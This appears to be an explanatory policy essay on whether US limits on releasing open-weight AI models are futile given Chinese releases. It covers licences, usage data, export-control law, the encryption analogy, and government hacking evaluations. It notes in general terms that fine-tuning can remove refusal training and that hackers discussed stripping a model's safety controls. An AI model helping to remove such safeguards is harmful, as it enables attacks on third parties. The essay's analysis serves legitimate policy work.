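# Chinese open-weight AI models and the limits of unilateral restriction

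## Open weights, the Chinese developers and the kinds of restriction

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the learned numbers that make it work, so anyone may download, run and modify it. Since January 2025, Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai have published most of the strongest open-weight models. The leading American developers, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, keep their best models on their own servers and sell access to them. Those models are usually some months ahead.

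A government that fears a model could help someone make a pathogen or break into computer networks may want to stop its own companies from publishing it. Critics argue that such a ban would be pointless because a Chinese company will publish a comparable model a few months later. The strength of this argument depends on what the government restricts and on a few technical facts about releasing a model for download.

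### What a developer publishes

A language model turns text into numbers, performs many multiplications and additions on them, and turns the result back into text. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out random, and training on trillions of words adjusts them until the output is useful. The weights then contain what the model has learned. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), an article in the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, compares the model to a brain and the weights to the hundreds of billions of values wired inside it.

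The largest models now have trillions of parameters. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, and the programmer Simon Willison put the download at 1.56 terabytes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). An ordinary hard disc can hold that, but running the model takes one or more servers full of data-centre hardware, because the chips need the weights in fast memory. Developers reduce the computation with a design called mixture of experts, which divides much of the network into many small parts, or experts, and sends each fragment of text through only a few of them. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 has 512 experts in each layer of this kind and uses eleven at a time, so 95 billion of its 2.4 trillion parameters are active for any one fragment, according to the model's page by Qwen, Alibaba's model team. The operator still has to keep all the weights available, even though each fragment uses only some of them.

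People often call such models "open source", which overstates what developers release. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that most releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. This matters less for risk than it might seem, because adapting a model to a new purpose requires the weights but not the original training data or full code.

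### Renting a model and having one

A closed model runs on machines belonging to its developer or a partner, and users send it requests over the internet. The developer can read or refuse a request, bar a customer or withdraw the model. The DeepLearning.AI article *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that in mid-June 2026 the US government allowed only citizens to use two of Anthropic's models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and that the company suspended Fable 5. Anthropic could suspend the model because it had not released the weights.

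Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone with the hardware can run it outside the developer's app and API. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, stress that these users can adapt the model while keeping their data private, which matters more to many of them than a small edge in performance. Other companies can also host the model and sell access to it. Within days of Kimi K3's launch, demand exceeded Moonshot's computing capacity and the company stopped taking new subscribers, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. When the weights came out, Willison found seven providers already offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, most of them at Moonshot's own price. So people without a server can still use an open-weight model through a company that its developer does not control.

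The downloadable version of a model sometimes has fewer features than the hosted one. Qwen's published weights handle only text, while the version on Alibaba's servers also accepts images and includes built-in tools.

### Why publication is final

A developer who deletes the download page can't delete the copies people have already made, and anyone with a copy can make more. Özcan and colleagues treat this as the main reason for care before release, because the developer can't recall a model that is later found to be dangerous.

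The safeguards are a separate weakness. Developers train a model to refuse certain requests, and the weights encode that behavior. Anyone who has the weights can train the model further on a modest set of new examples, which is known as fine-tuning, until it no longer refuses. Özcan and colleagues describe this as cheap and easy, and add that well-meaning users can damage the safeguards by accident while fine-tuning for something harmless. Closed models are also vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. But the developer of a closed model can watch for jailbreaks and put filters around the model, while a user who runs the weights at home can leave the filters off.

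Keeping a skill out of the model in the first place may be a more durable precaution. Moonshot says it did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, by removing hacking data before it released the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). A user who wanted the skill back would have to teach it to the model, which should take more work than switching off a refusal, though it is unclear from the company's statement how much more.

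Licences give little protection against misuse. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta's terms forbade military use of its open-weight models, but the Chinese military allegedly used them anyway. They also concede that, as of July 2025, nobody had seen widespread catastrophic misuse of an open-weight model. The case for caution rests on what more capable models might make possible.

### The Chinese releases

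In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. ChatGPT appeared the next month. Many Chinese laboratories, hurrying to respond, at first built on Llama, Meta's open-weight model. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a startup in Hangzhou, released R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. Alarmed investors sold shares in the chip maker Nvidia, which lost more market value in one day than any company had before in US stock market history. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute it.

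This was a change from earlier releases. Meinhardt and colleagues note that DeepSeek's previous model, V3, came with limits on redistribution and large-scale commercial use, and that Alibaba had reserved some versions of Qwen 2.5 for research. Alibaba released Qwen3 in 2025 under Apache 2.0, another permissive licence. Even Baidu, whose chief executive had been one of the most outspoken Chinese advocates of closed models, published the weights of Ernie 4.5 that June. By the end of the year, more than a dozen Chinese organisations were releasing powerful models openly.

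The models of 2026 are much larger. DeepSeek V4 followed in April, and its Pro version has 1.6 trillion parameters, a size that only Meituan's LongCat-2.0 matched in China before Kimi K3, according to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*. Z.ai, the Beijing company formerly named Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 in June. Accounts date the release to either 13 or 16 June because Z.ai gave paying subscribers to its coding plan access on 13 June but kept the weights closed for three more days, then published them under the MIT licence, according to Willison (2026), *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, also reports that the download page was created on 16 June.

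Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, according to The Wire China, and published the weights on 27 July. K3's licence is stricter than DeepSeek's or Z.ai's. A company that sells access to models as a service must make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if its group takes in more than 20 million dollars over twelve months.

Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max on its cloud on 3 August and promised to release the weights the following week (Alibaba, 2026). It released them late on 12 August, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *阿里正式开放Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B模型权重* (2026). The weights carry Alibaba's own commercial licence, as 华尔街见闻's *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同* notes. Before this release, Alibaba had kept its Max models, the largest in each generation, closed.

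Z.ai then broke the pattern by delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights because of the model's cybersecurity skills. *China's Z.AI Unveils GLM-5.3, Says It Leads Open-Source AI Models*, by Xu, reports that Z.ai announced the model on 14 August and that it uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, with a great deal of further training. Z.ai did release the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, under the MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, another DeepLearning.AI article.

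Kimi K3.1 Pro is the newest of the large releases. Moonshot opened it to paying users on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, remarked that no previous model intended for open release had scored so close to the top of the field. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that the weights were out, again under Moonshot's own licence.

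These dates show that the developers usually sell access first and publish the weights within two weeks. This gives them a short time to change their minds, and Z.ai used that time with GLM-5.3. The move towards permissive licences that Meinhardt and colleagues observed in 2025 has also partly reversed for the largest models. The new terms protect revenue and matter to large hosting companies, but a criminal with a copy of the weights can ignore them.

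### How widely people use them

Nobody has a full count of open-weight model use, since people can run downloaded models on their own machines unobserved. The usual substitute is the number of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site where developers post weights. Meinhardt and colleagues put Chinese developers' share of these downloads at 17.1 percent between August 2024 and August 2025, compared with 15.8 percent for American developers. In July 2026, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua cited Hugging Face data that put the Chinese share over the past year at 41 percent, the largest of any country (*China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models*, 2026). The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, and automated systems can download one model many times, but the Chinese share has clearly risen.

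Scientific papers give a better idea of what people do with the models. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched some 21 million articles for language models that researchers had used, not merely mentioned. Among papers from the first half of 2026 that relied on a single family of models, 44.0 percent used an open-weight one, and Chinese models made up 60.5 percent of that use. Chinese open-weight models therefore accounted for a little over a quarter of all such papers, while OpenAI's GPT family still accounted for 44.2 percent. Much of the Chinese share comes from China itself, and in science elsewhere the Chinese models are common but not dominant. After adjusting for other differences between the papers, Dunivin estimates that 37.1 percent of those with a Chinese institution among their affiliations used a Chinese open-weight model, against 9.2 percent of those with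 no visible link to China.

### Four things a government can restrict

The most direct measure is for a government to limit what its own developers may publish, either by forbidding open release above some level of capability or by requiring tests first. Özcan and colleagues propose a graded version, in which developers release a model openly only when there is credible evidence that the risks can be kept in check. When they wrote, in July 2025, the United States had no enforceable rules specifically for open-weight models. The European Union had a voluntary code that advised safety measures before any release, open or closed. China's rules on generative AI dealt mostly with areas such as content control and intellectual property.

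A government can instead restrict what people in its own country do with foreign weights. It might bar public agencies from using a Chinese model or forbid cloud companies to host one. A hosting ban could be enforced against businesses like the seven providers of Kimi K3, which have customers and an address, but a copy on a private server is much harder to find.

Limits on foreigners' access to closed models rely on the developer, who can check who is requesting access. The June 2026 restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was of this type. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* notes that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 one day later, and suggests that such measures make open-weight models more attractive.

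Finally, a government can withhold what developers need to build models. The American chip controls of 2022 are the main example. They take effect long before a developer has a model to publish, and they have shaped what Chinese companies make. Meinhardt and colleagues connect the popularity of the mixture-of-experts design in China with the shortage of computing power.

The futility argument holds that a limit brings no safety because the rival publishes comparable models anyway. It applies chiefly to limits on publishing at home, where the government withholds a downloadable model of roughly the same ability as those the Chinese developers release. It applies partly to limits on foreigners' access, because a customer whom Anthropic has to turn away can download GLM-5.2 and lose only whatever Fable 5 does better. It hardly applies to rules on using or hosting Chinese weights, which would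 have no purpose if those weights were not available; the usual worry about such rules is enforcement. Chip controls affect the argument's premise, because if they slow the Chinese developers enough, the comparable model will arrive late or not at all, and a limit on publishing at home would protect more.

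## The argument that unilateral restriction is futile

The futility argument packs together several claims, and a reader can accept some of them and reject others. For a model that a government wants to keep off the internet, the argument runs:

1. A comparable foreign model is available for download, or soon will be.
2. The people the government worries about can get that model and use it to do the harm in question.
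3. The government cannot stop the foreign developer from releasing it.
4. So the restriction prevents no harm, and only its costs remain.

The word "soon" weakens the argument. If the foreign model is already out, the restriction can no longer prevent anything. If it comes out in six months, the restriction could still prevent whatever people would have done with the American model in that time. Concluding that the restriction is futile then also requires assuming that a six-month delay has almost no value.

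### Who argues this

*Model Panic*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, is the bluntest recent version of this argument. R Street argues that a government can restrict access to a model without restricting access to its capabilities. Its main example is Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026 that can find and exploit software flaws largely by itself. To give defenders a head start, Anthropic limited access to a small group of organisations, under the name Project Glasswing. Within weeks, according to R Street, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle got comparable results on the same programs by running older open-weight models in parallel.

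This is fair evidence that more than one model can supply a capability. It is weaker evidence about Chinese releases, since Aisle's models were American, and about attackers, since flaws are easier to find in a program already known to have them. R Street's other example is more relevant. Within weeks of the release of GLM-5.2, security researchers found that it performed about as well as leading American models on tests of finding vulnerabilities, and hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how to remove its safety controls. That bears directly on the second premise, although discussion of an attack tool is weaker evidence than its use.

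*Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, an article on the law and security website Just Security, argues that a ban on American open-weight releases probably could not slow China and would steer the rest of the world towards Chinese models. An earlier article on the same site, *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race*, mainly argues that people would use intermediaries or theft to evade controls on who may download an open model. This objection does not depend on China having its own AI industry.

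In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, doubts that any single country can contain files that people copy across borders so easily. If a government restricts access without offering an alternative, Gomes expects users to move to informal channels and to providers outside Western rules, where nobody can audit what they do.

### Futile, costly and counterproductive

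These writers conflate three conclusions that need different evidence. A restriction is futile if it prevents no harm. It causes losses if it deprives people of something, such as sales, research or a useful tool. It backfires if it makes the public less safe.

R Street's account of June 2026 shows how easily the three merge. R Street reports that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were offline worldwide for 18 days after the Commerce Department acted against them on 12 June. It argues that this helped Chinese competitors and showed foreign customers that Washington could switch off the American models they relied on. Both harms are real, but they would have occurred even if the shutdown had prevented a serious attack, so they aren't evidence of whether it did.

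Showing that a restriction backfires requires evidence that users switch to models nobody monitors, and that more harm follows than would have happened otherwise. Gomes offers some evidence for the first claim. In December 2025 the US Department of Justice announced that it had broken up a network that smuggled at least 160 million dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, 69 percent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools they had been told not to use. People do evade rules, but neither figure concerns a limit on publishing weights or measures harm. Gomes concludes, more cautiously than the paper's title suggests, that access limits can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, but that the gain may disappear if governments provide no supervised alternative, such as subsidised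 access to monitored cloud computing.

The claim that restriction is futile is also in tension with the claim that it badly hurts users. If GLM-5.2 can do everything Fable 5 does, a customer who loses Fable 5 can switch and lose little. If the customer loses a lot, GLM-5.2 is not a full substitute, and an attacker who has to switch will probably lose something too. In either case, Anthropic loses revenue and the United States may lose influence. But someone who claims both that the Chinese model is just as good and that users suffer badly without the American one has to explain why attackers would lose less by switching than customers would. One possible reason is that an attacker may need to find only one vulnerability, while a bank wants support contracts and a supplier its lawyers approve of. Whether attackers do lose less still has to be shown for the particular attack.

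### Measuring what a release adds

The first premise depends on what counts as "comparable". The usual starting point is marginal risk, defined in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) as the risk of deliberate misuse that an open model adds beyond the risk from closed models or older technology such as web search. The paper proposes six steps for estimating it. The analyst first identifies the threat and who would carry it out, then describes the risk that exists without open models and the defences already in place. The analyst then presents evidence that open models add to the risk, judges how easily defenders could respond, and states the assumptions behind the analysis.

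Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They also assessed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for the job and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because anyone could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person and run it on a laptop, and people had already done so.

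The first of those judgements dates from February 2024, when Llama 2 was a prominent open model. It rested on the stated assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Mythos is a good reason to repeat the assessment with the same method.

Kapoor and colleagues' framework leaves the choice of baseline to the analyst, and that choice strongly affects any assessment of a limit on American releases. The baseline should clearly include the Chinese weights that anyone can download today. It is less clear whether it should include weights that a Chinese company will probably publish next spring, which again depends on what counts as "soon". Kapoor and colleagues also say that their framework can't determine whether a model should be released, because it doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits or account for unforeseen dangers.

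Chinese developers use the same idea. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote on behalf of Z.ai and the AI safety group Concordia AI, recommends the most intensive testing for an open release that exceeds the best closed models, standard testing for one that matches them, and lighter measures for one well below them. Tse and colleagues also warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases even when each one looks acceptable. If every developer compares its new model with the last one another developer published, each release adds little but the total risk keeps rising. An American company could point to a Chinese model and the Chinese company to an American one, and neither would ever find that its own release was decisive. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers periodically review the cumulative trend, which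 would help, provided they compare against a fixed date rather than the previous month.

### The legal test of foreign availability

American export law has dealt with a similar question for decades. The Export Administration Act, as published by Justia, barred the president, with some exceptions, from controlling exports of goods that buyers could get abroad without restriction, in enough quantity and of good enough quality to defeat the control. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, sets out the detailed rules in part 768 of its regulations, *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*. Officials wrote these rules for licensed goods and software, not for files that a company posts publicly, but the rules define terms that the futility argument leaves vague.

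An item must be available in fact, meaning that a country makes it or can get it from a third country. The Bureau accepts evidence such as sales receipts, shipping documents and advertisements. Published weights easily meet this test because the download page is the evidence, but a model that analysts merely expect does not. A government that followed this approach would keep its restriction until the foreign model appeared and then reconsider. The rules let the Bureau revisit a finding when conditions change.

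The item must also come from a non-US source, meaning one outside American jurisdiction, and Z.ai and Moonshot qualify. But the applicant is also expected to report how much the foreign item is based on US technology and which US-controlled parts it contains. These details could complicate the case for a Chinese model if its developer trained it on American chips or on the outputs of an American model. If the foreign supply depends on American inputs, Washington may be able to reduce it, and the third premise becomes doubtful.

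Open-weight models meet the quantity element because published weights can be copied as many times as people want. For physical goods, quantity can be decisive. A foreign factory that makes ten machine tools a year does not defeat a control on machine tools, so the Bureau looks at inventories, serial production and spare capacity. The hardware to run copied weights is still scarce, which may stop a hobbyist but is a much smaller obstacle for a state or a well-funded gang.

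The remaining criterion is comparable quality. The regulation lists function, technological approach, performance thresholds, maintainability, service life, and any other attribute relevant to the purpose of the control. The last item is the most useful for AI. A government that withholds a model because of its hacking skill should compare hacking skill. *Model Panic* puts GLM-5.2 within one percentage point of leading American models, but an overall score like that can hide a wide gap on the task that worried the government, or suggest a gap when there is none on that task. Since quantity is no longer in doubt, most disputes about whether a Chinese model defeats an American restriction are about the model's quality on specific tasks.

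For exports to a controlled country such as China, the legal test is whether the control limits that country's military potential, whereas marginal risk covers anyone who might misuse the model. As Just Security's earlier article points out, the two can diverge because a state like China may already have powerful closed models, while smaller groups rely more on open ones. Withholding an American model might therefore hinder an extortion gang without affecting the Chinese military.

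The president can override a finding of foreign availability on national security grounds and keep the control in place for six months, then for up to twelve more if talks are progressing. During that time the government must negotiate with the source country to end the availability. If the talks fail, the Bureau lifts the control. The officials who designed this procedure therefore did not assume the third premise was true, but gave the government a deadline to find out. The U.S. Code is also milder than the futility argument. It describes unilateral controls on items widely available abroad as generally "less effective", and coordinated controls as the most effective.

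### Encryption in the 1990s

Opponents of limits on AI models often point to encryption, which the US government tried for years to keep from spreading. Encryption scrambles a message with a secret number called a key, and a longer key takes longer to guess. In the mid-1990s an American company could fairly easily export mass-market software with 40-bit keys, but usually needed a State Department licence for anything stronger. The old government standard, DES, used 56-bit keys, which allow 65,536 times as many possibilities.

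The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter in a study of cryptography policy, identified two purposes for the controls after talks with senior officials: to delay the spread of strong encryption, and to give the government a way to watch and influence what companies built. Preventing the spread altogether was never the stated aim, and intelligence officials accepted that they would gradually lose the ability to read foreign messages.

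The government dealt with the obvious objection to encryption controls, that comparable products were available abroad, by exempting encryption from the foreign availability test. In November 1996, President Clinton prepared to move commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list, where the law normally requires foreign availability to be considered. In his order, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996), he declared that exports could do harm even where comparable foreign products "are or appear to be available", and that the government could not discuss the facts publicly without exposing classified information. Part 768 of the Export Administration Regulations still contains the exemption for encryption.

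A survey begun in 1993 had found 656 foreign encryption products in 29 countries by December 1997. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, raised the count to 805 in 35 countries and judged foreign and American products comparable in quality on average. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed campaign against US export controls on encryption, paid for part of that work. The report also describes how Brokat, a German start-up, won half the European internet banking market after offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers.

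The count of 805 overstates the case, though. Hoffman and colleagues could identify strong algorithms in at least 167 of the products, about a fifth of the total. They also summarise an earlier study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency, which found that American software still dominated world markets in 1996 and raised the possibility that some foreign products were less secure than their labels claimed. Buyers often couldn't tell whether a product was as secure as claimed. The quality of foreign products was in dispute then too, and the number available did not settle it.

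In January 2000 the government lifted most of its controls on encryption exports. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed companies to export encryption of any strength to non-government users, and retail products to governments as well. According to the Bureau's *2001 Foreign Policy Report*, companies still had to submit products for review before sale and report exports afterwards, and the government still reviewed sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and militaries. George Washington University's *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products*, a web page about the 1999 research, describes the research as "arguably leading to changes" in the controls. A stronger claim would be hard to justify for a single survey. The argument came back in 2016, when some members of Congress wanted to require police access to encrypted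 data. The Intercept's *New Survey Suggests U.S. Encryption Ban Would Just Send Market Overseas* (2016) reported that Bruce Schneier and two other researchers had found at least 865 encryption products, more than 500 from outside the United States.

Gomes thinks the controls failed because code is easy to copy, and adds that open weights resemble encryption more than they resemble centrifuges. But whether the controls failed depends on their goal. A Department of Commerce report after the 1996 order concluded that the control was achieving its purpose, which it defined as denying exports that would be contrary to American interests. Almost any enforced export control succeeds by that standard. The policy plainly failed to stop strong encryption. It may have partly succeeded in delaying it, which was the goal officials had given the National Research Council, since most of the foreign products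 in the 1999 survey were not known to use strong algorithms, and the 1996 government study suggested that the controls might have discouraged American companies from building better security into ordinary software. That delay also left ordinary users with weaker protection, so it is unclear whether it was worth having.

The analogy between encryption and AI fails in several ways. A small company could write good encryption software from published methods, which is why it turned up in Estonia, Mexico and the Isle of Man. Training a leading AI model takes an enormous amount of computing power, and most of the strongest open models come from a few companies in one country, so the supply is easier to negotiate over or disrupt. Once an encryption key is too long to guess, a foreign product with that key length is a substitute for years, provided its developers made no mistakes. AI models keep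 improving, so a foreign model that was adequate last year may be no substitute for this year's American one, and the comparison has to be repeated with each generation. Strong encryption also mainly protects the person who has it. American officials feared losing their own ability to listen in, whereas the fear about open weights is that someone will use them to attack others. Widespread strong encryption turned out to be quite tolerable, but that doesn't guarantee the same for widespread access to AI that can hack as well as an expert.

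### Models below and above the open frontier

Participants in the encryption debate treated whether comparable products existed abroad as a yes-or-no question. For AI, it is more useful to ask how a model compares with the open frontier, meaning the capability of the best open-weight model available at the time, whoever made it.

Suppose the best downloadable model has skill *F* at some harmful task, and an American company is considering whether to publish a model with skill *m*. If *m* is no higher than *F*, publication gives attackers no additional skill. If *m* is higher, publication gives them a model that is better by *m* − *F* than any they could otherwise download, until another developer publishes one as good. This comparison applies to one task at a time, because the same model can be worse than the best downloadable models at chemistry and better than them at hacking.

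The futility argument is strong for models below the frontier. If anyone can download Kimi K3, stopping an American company from publishing a weaker model denies attackers very little, while the people who would have used that model lose out. Export law has a close parallel. Once the Secretary of Commerce has lifted national security controls on an item because of foreign availability, the Secretary also lifts them on similar items that are no more capable.

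Small models are an exception. A model weaker than Kimi K3 that runs on a laptop could still be the best one that people without a server can run privately. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools, from skilled developers with a single server, professional teams, and actors with the resources of an AI company. In effect, each budget has its own frontier. Renting access from a host narrows the differences, but users then depend again on a company that can refuse them.

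The argument does not hold, at least for a time, for models more capable than any that Chinese companies have released. If Anthropic published the weights of a model that was better at hacking than any of these, attackers everywhere would gain capabilities they did not already have. Chinese developers would also gain, since they could build on the stronger model as many of them once built on Llama. Because published weights cannot be recalled, a company can correct the mistake of withholding them for too long but not the mistake of publishing them.

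The argument that Chinese companies will publish anyway works better against some restrictions than others. A blanket ban on American open releases would mostly affect models that make no difference to attackers. A rule limited to models more capable than any already openly available would cover the releases that could make a difference, including models that the leading American companies currently choose not to release openly.

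The argument that even this narrower rule is futile requires assumptions that aren't needed for models below the frontier. Chinese developers would have to match the withheld model at the dangerous tasks, and do so soon enough that defenders gain little from the delay. They would also have to do it without American chips or model outputs that Washington could cut off. A leak of the American weights would make the rule futile even if no Chinese developer released a comparable model.

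The futility argument also depends on Chinese developers continuing to publish their best work. R Street reports that Beijing appears to be considering limits on overseas access to China's most advanced models, and takes this as a reason for the United States to build up its own open models. But this possibility also weakens R Street's claim that restricting American open models is futile, because if Beijing imposed such limits, the best openly available models would improve more slowly and an American restriction would protect for longer.

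## When a Chinese model counts as a substitute

The futility argument assumes that people who would misuse an American model could do the same harm with a Chinese one. For that, the Chinese model has to be an adequate substitute, meaning good enough for a particular user and task, even if the American model is better at other things.

Whether a Chinese model can substitute for an American one depends on the task, even within hacking. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's scores on two hacking tests, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find software flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8 percent. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent and Mythos 5 scored 78.0 percent. On these figures, GLM-5.3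 could substitute for Mythos 5 in finding flaws, but Mythos 5 is still better at building attacks.

Whether a Chinese model counts as a substitute depends as much on the user as on the task. Hugging Face, investigating a breach that involved OpenAI's models, turned to GLM-5.2 after the safeguards on leading American models stopped them from helping, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. GLM-5.2 was less capable but more useful, because Hugging Face could use it for the investigation. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that most criminal groups aren't held up by any single difficult task, so a fairly good model that they run privately could help them at many stages of an attack. Breaches in South Korea fit this argument. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several banks and other financial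 institutions there with an AI tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, according to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee. The attacker didn't need GLM-5.3, which was already available and was the strongest open-weight model at hacking.

For many customers, Chinese models are already substitutes in ordinary programming. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic so much money, whereas almost nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for paid work. KrASIA reported that GLM-5.3 ranked second to Claude Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, a test built from difficult software projects.

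### How to read a lag

Researchers measure an open-weight model's lag by counting the months between the release of the closed model it matches and its own release. *How far behind are open models?* gives an example in which OpenAI's o1-preview was the first model to pass a certain score and DeepSeek's R1 passed it 4.3 months later.

This calculation measures how old the abilities of today's best open-weight model are. A government deciding whether to withhold a new model needs to know how long that model will stay unmatched, which nobody can measure until another developer has matched it. The two figures can differ a lot when progress is uneven. If a new closed model is a large advance, the best open-weight model may match a closed model that is only four months old but need another year to match the new one.

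The measured lag also depends on the choice of test. Cloutier and colleagues warn against using one fixed set of tests for every generation of models, because old tests become too easy and hide the gap. The first model to reach a given score may also have been lucky. Since researchers often test more closed models than open ones, this can make the lag look longer than it is. Results also depend on how much computing a model is allowed. The Decoder reports a study by Lyptus Research that rated models by how long a human would need for the hacking tasks they could do. GPT-5.3 Codex managed 3.1-hour tasks with two million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and 10.5-hour tasks with ten million. Lyptus put open models 5.7 months behind, but such a large gain from extra tokens suggests some caution about the precision of that figure.

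### The British and American measurements

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, is the first public estimate of that gap from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). It covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. The easiest were suited to a technically trained person with little security experience, and the hardest to someone with ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 performed about as well at every level as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

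AISI also had the models attack simulated computer networks. One, called The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading model at hacking even when it came out. AISI's overall estimate of 4 to 7 months therefore fits GLM-5.2 well but understates DeepSeek's lag on long attacks.

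The Chinese models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both always solved, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost $0.28, so DeepSeek could make more than 40 attempts for the price of one by Opus. Low prices help much less when a model stalls, as both Chinese models did on the simulated network.

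AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it used only a few networks. Those networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. When a model stalled, AISI can't tell whether it lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long task. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It also warns against applying the result to skills other than hacking, or assuming that open-weight models will soon repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

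The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. CAISI earlier put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2 overall and with Opus 4.6 at hacking, models that were six and four months older, respectively. CAISI combines results from many tests using a method based on item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together. On its scale, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten, raising an even chance to ten in eleven.

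The individual scores vary much more than the overall match suggests. On one set of school mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent and Mythos Preview 99.5. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent and Mythos Preview 80.1. Z.ai had placed its model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test. Developers cannot train on questions they have never seen, so a private test is better evidence of whether a customer could switch.

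The institutes disagree mostly because they measured different things. AISI's five-month estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro is based on short hacking tasks, while CAISI's eight-month estimate also covers software, science and mathematics. When both tested GLM-5.2 on hacking, they matched it to the same model, Opus 4.6.

The estimates agree less clearly on the trend. AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months is a real narrowing on its own tests, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. CAISI's estimate also fell, from eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2, but these are two models from different companies, released two months apart. The research group Epoch AI found no such narrowing in its index of general capability. It first put the average lag at three months, and later at four months for the period since January 2026. Open-weight models have kept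 pace with a fast-moving frontier, but it is not clear that they are steadily catching up.

### Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together and published their first results, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights. K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was well behind the best American models. On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

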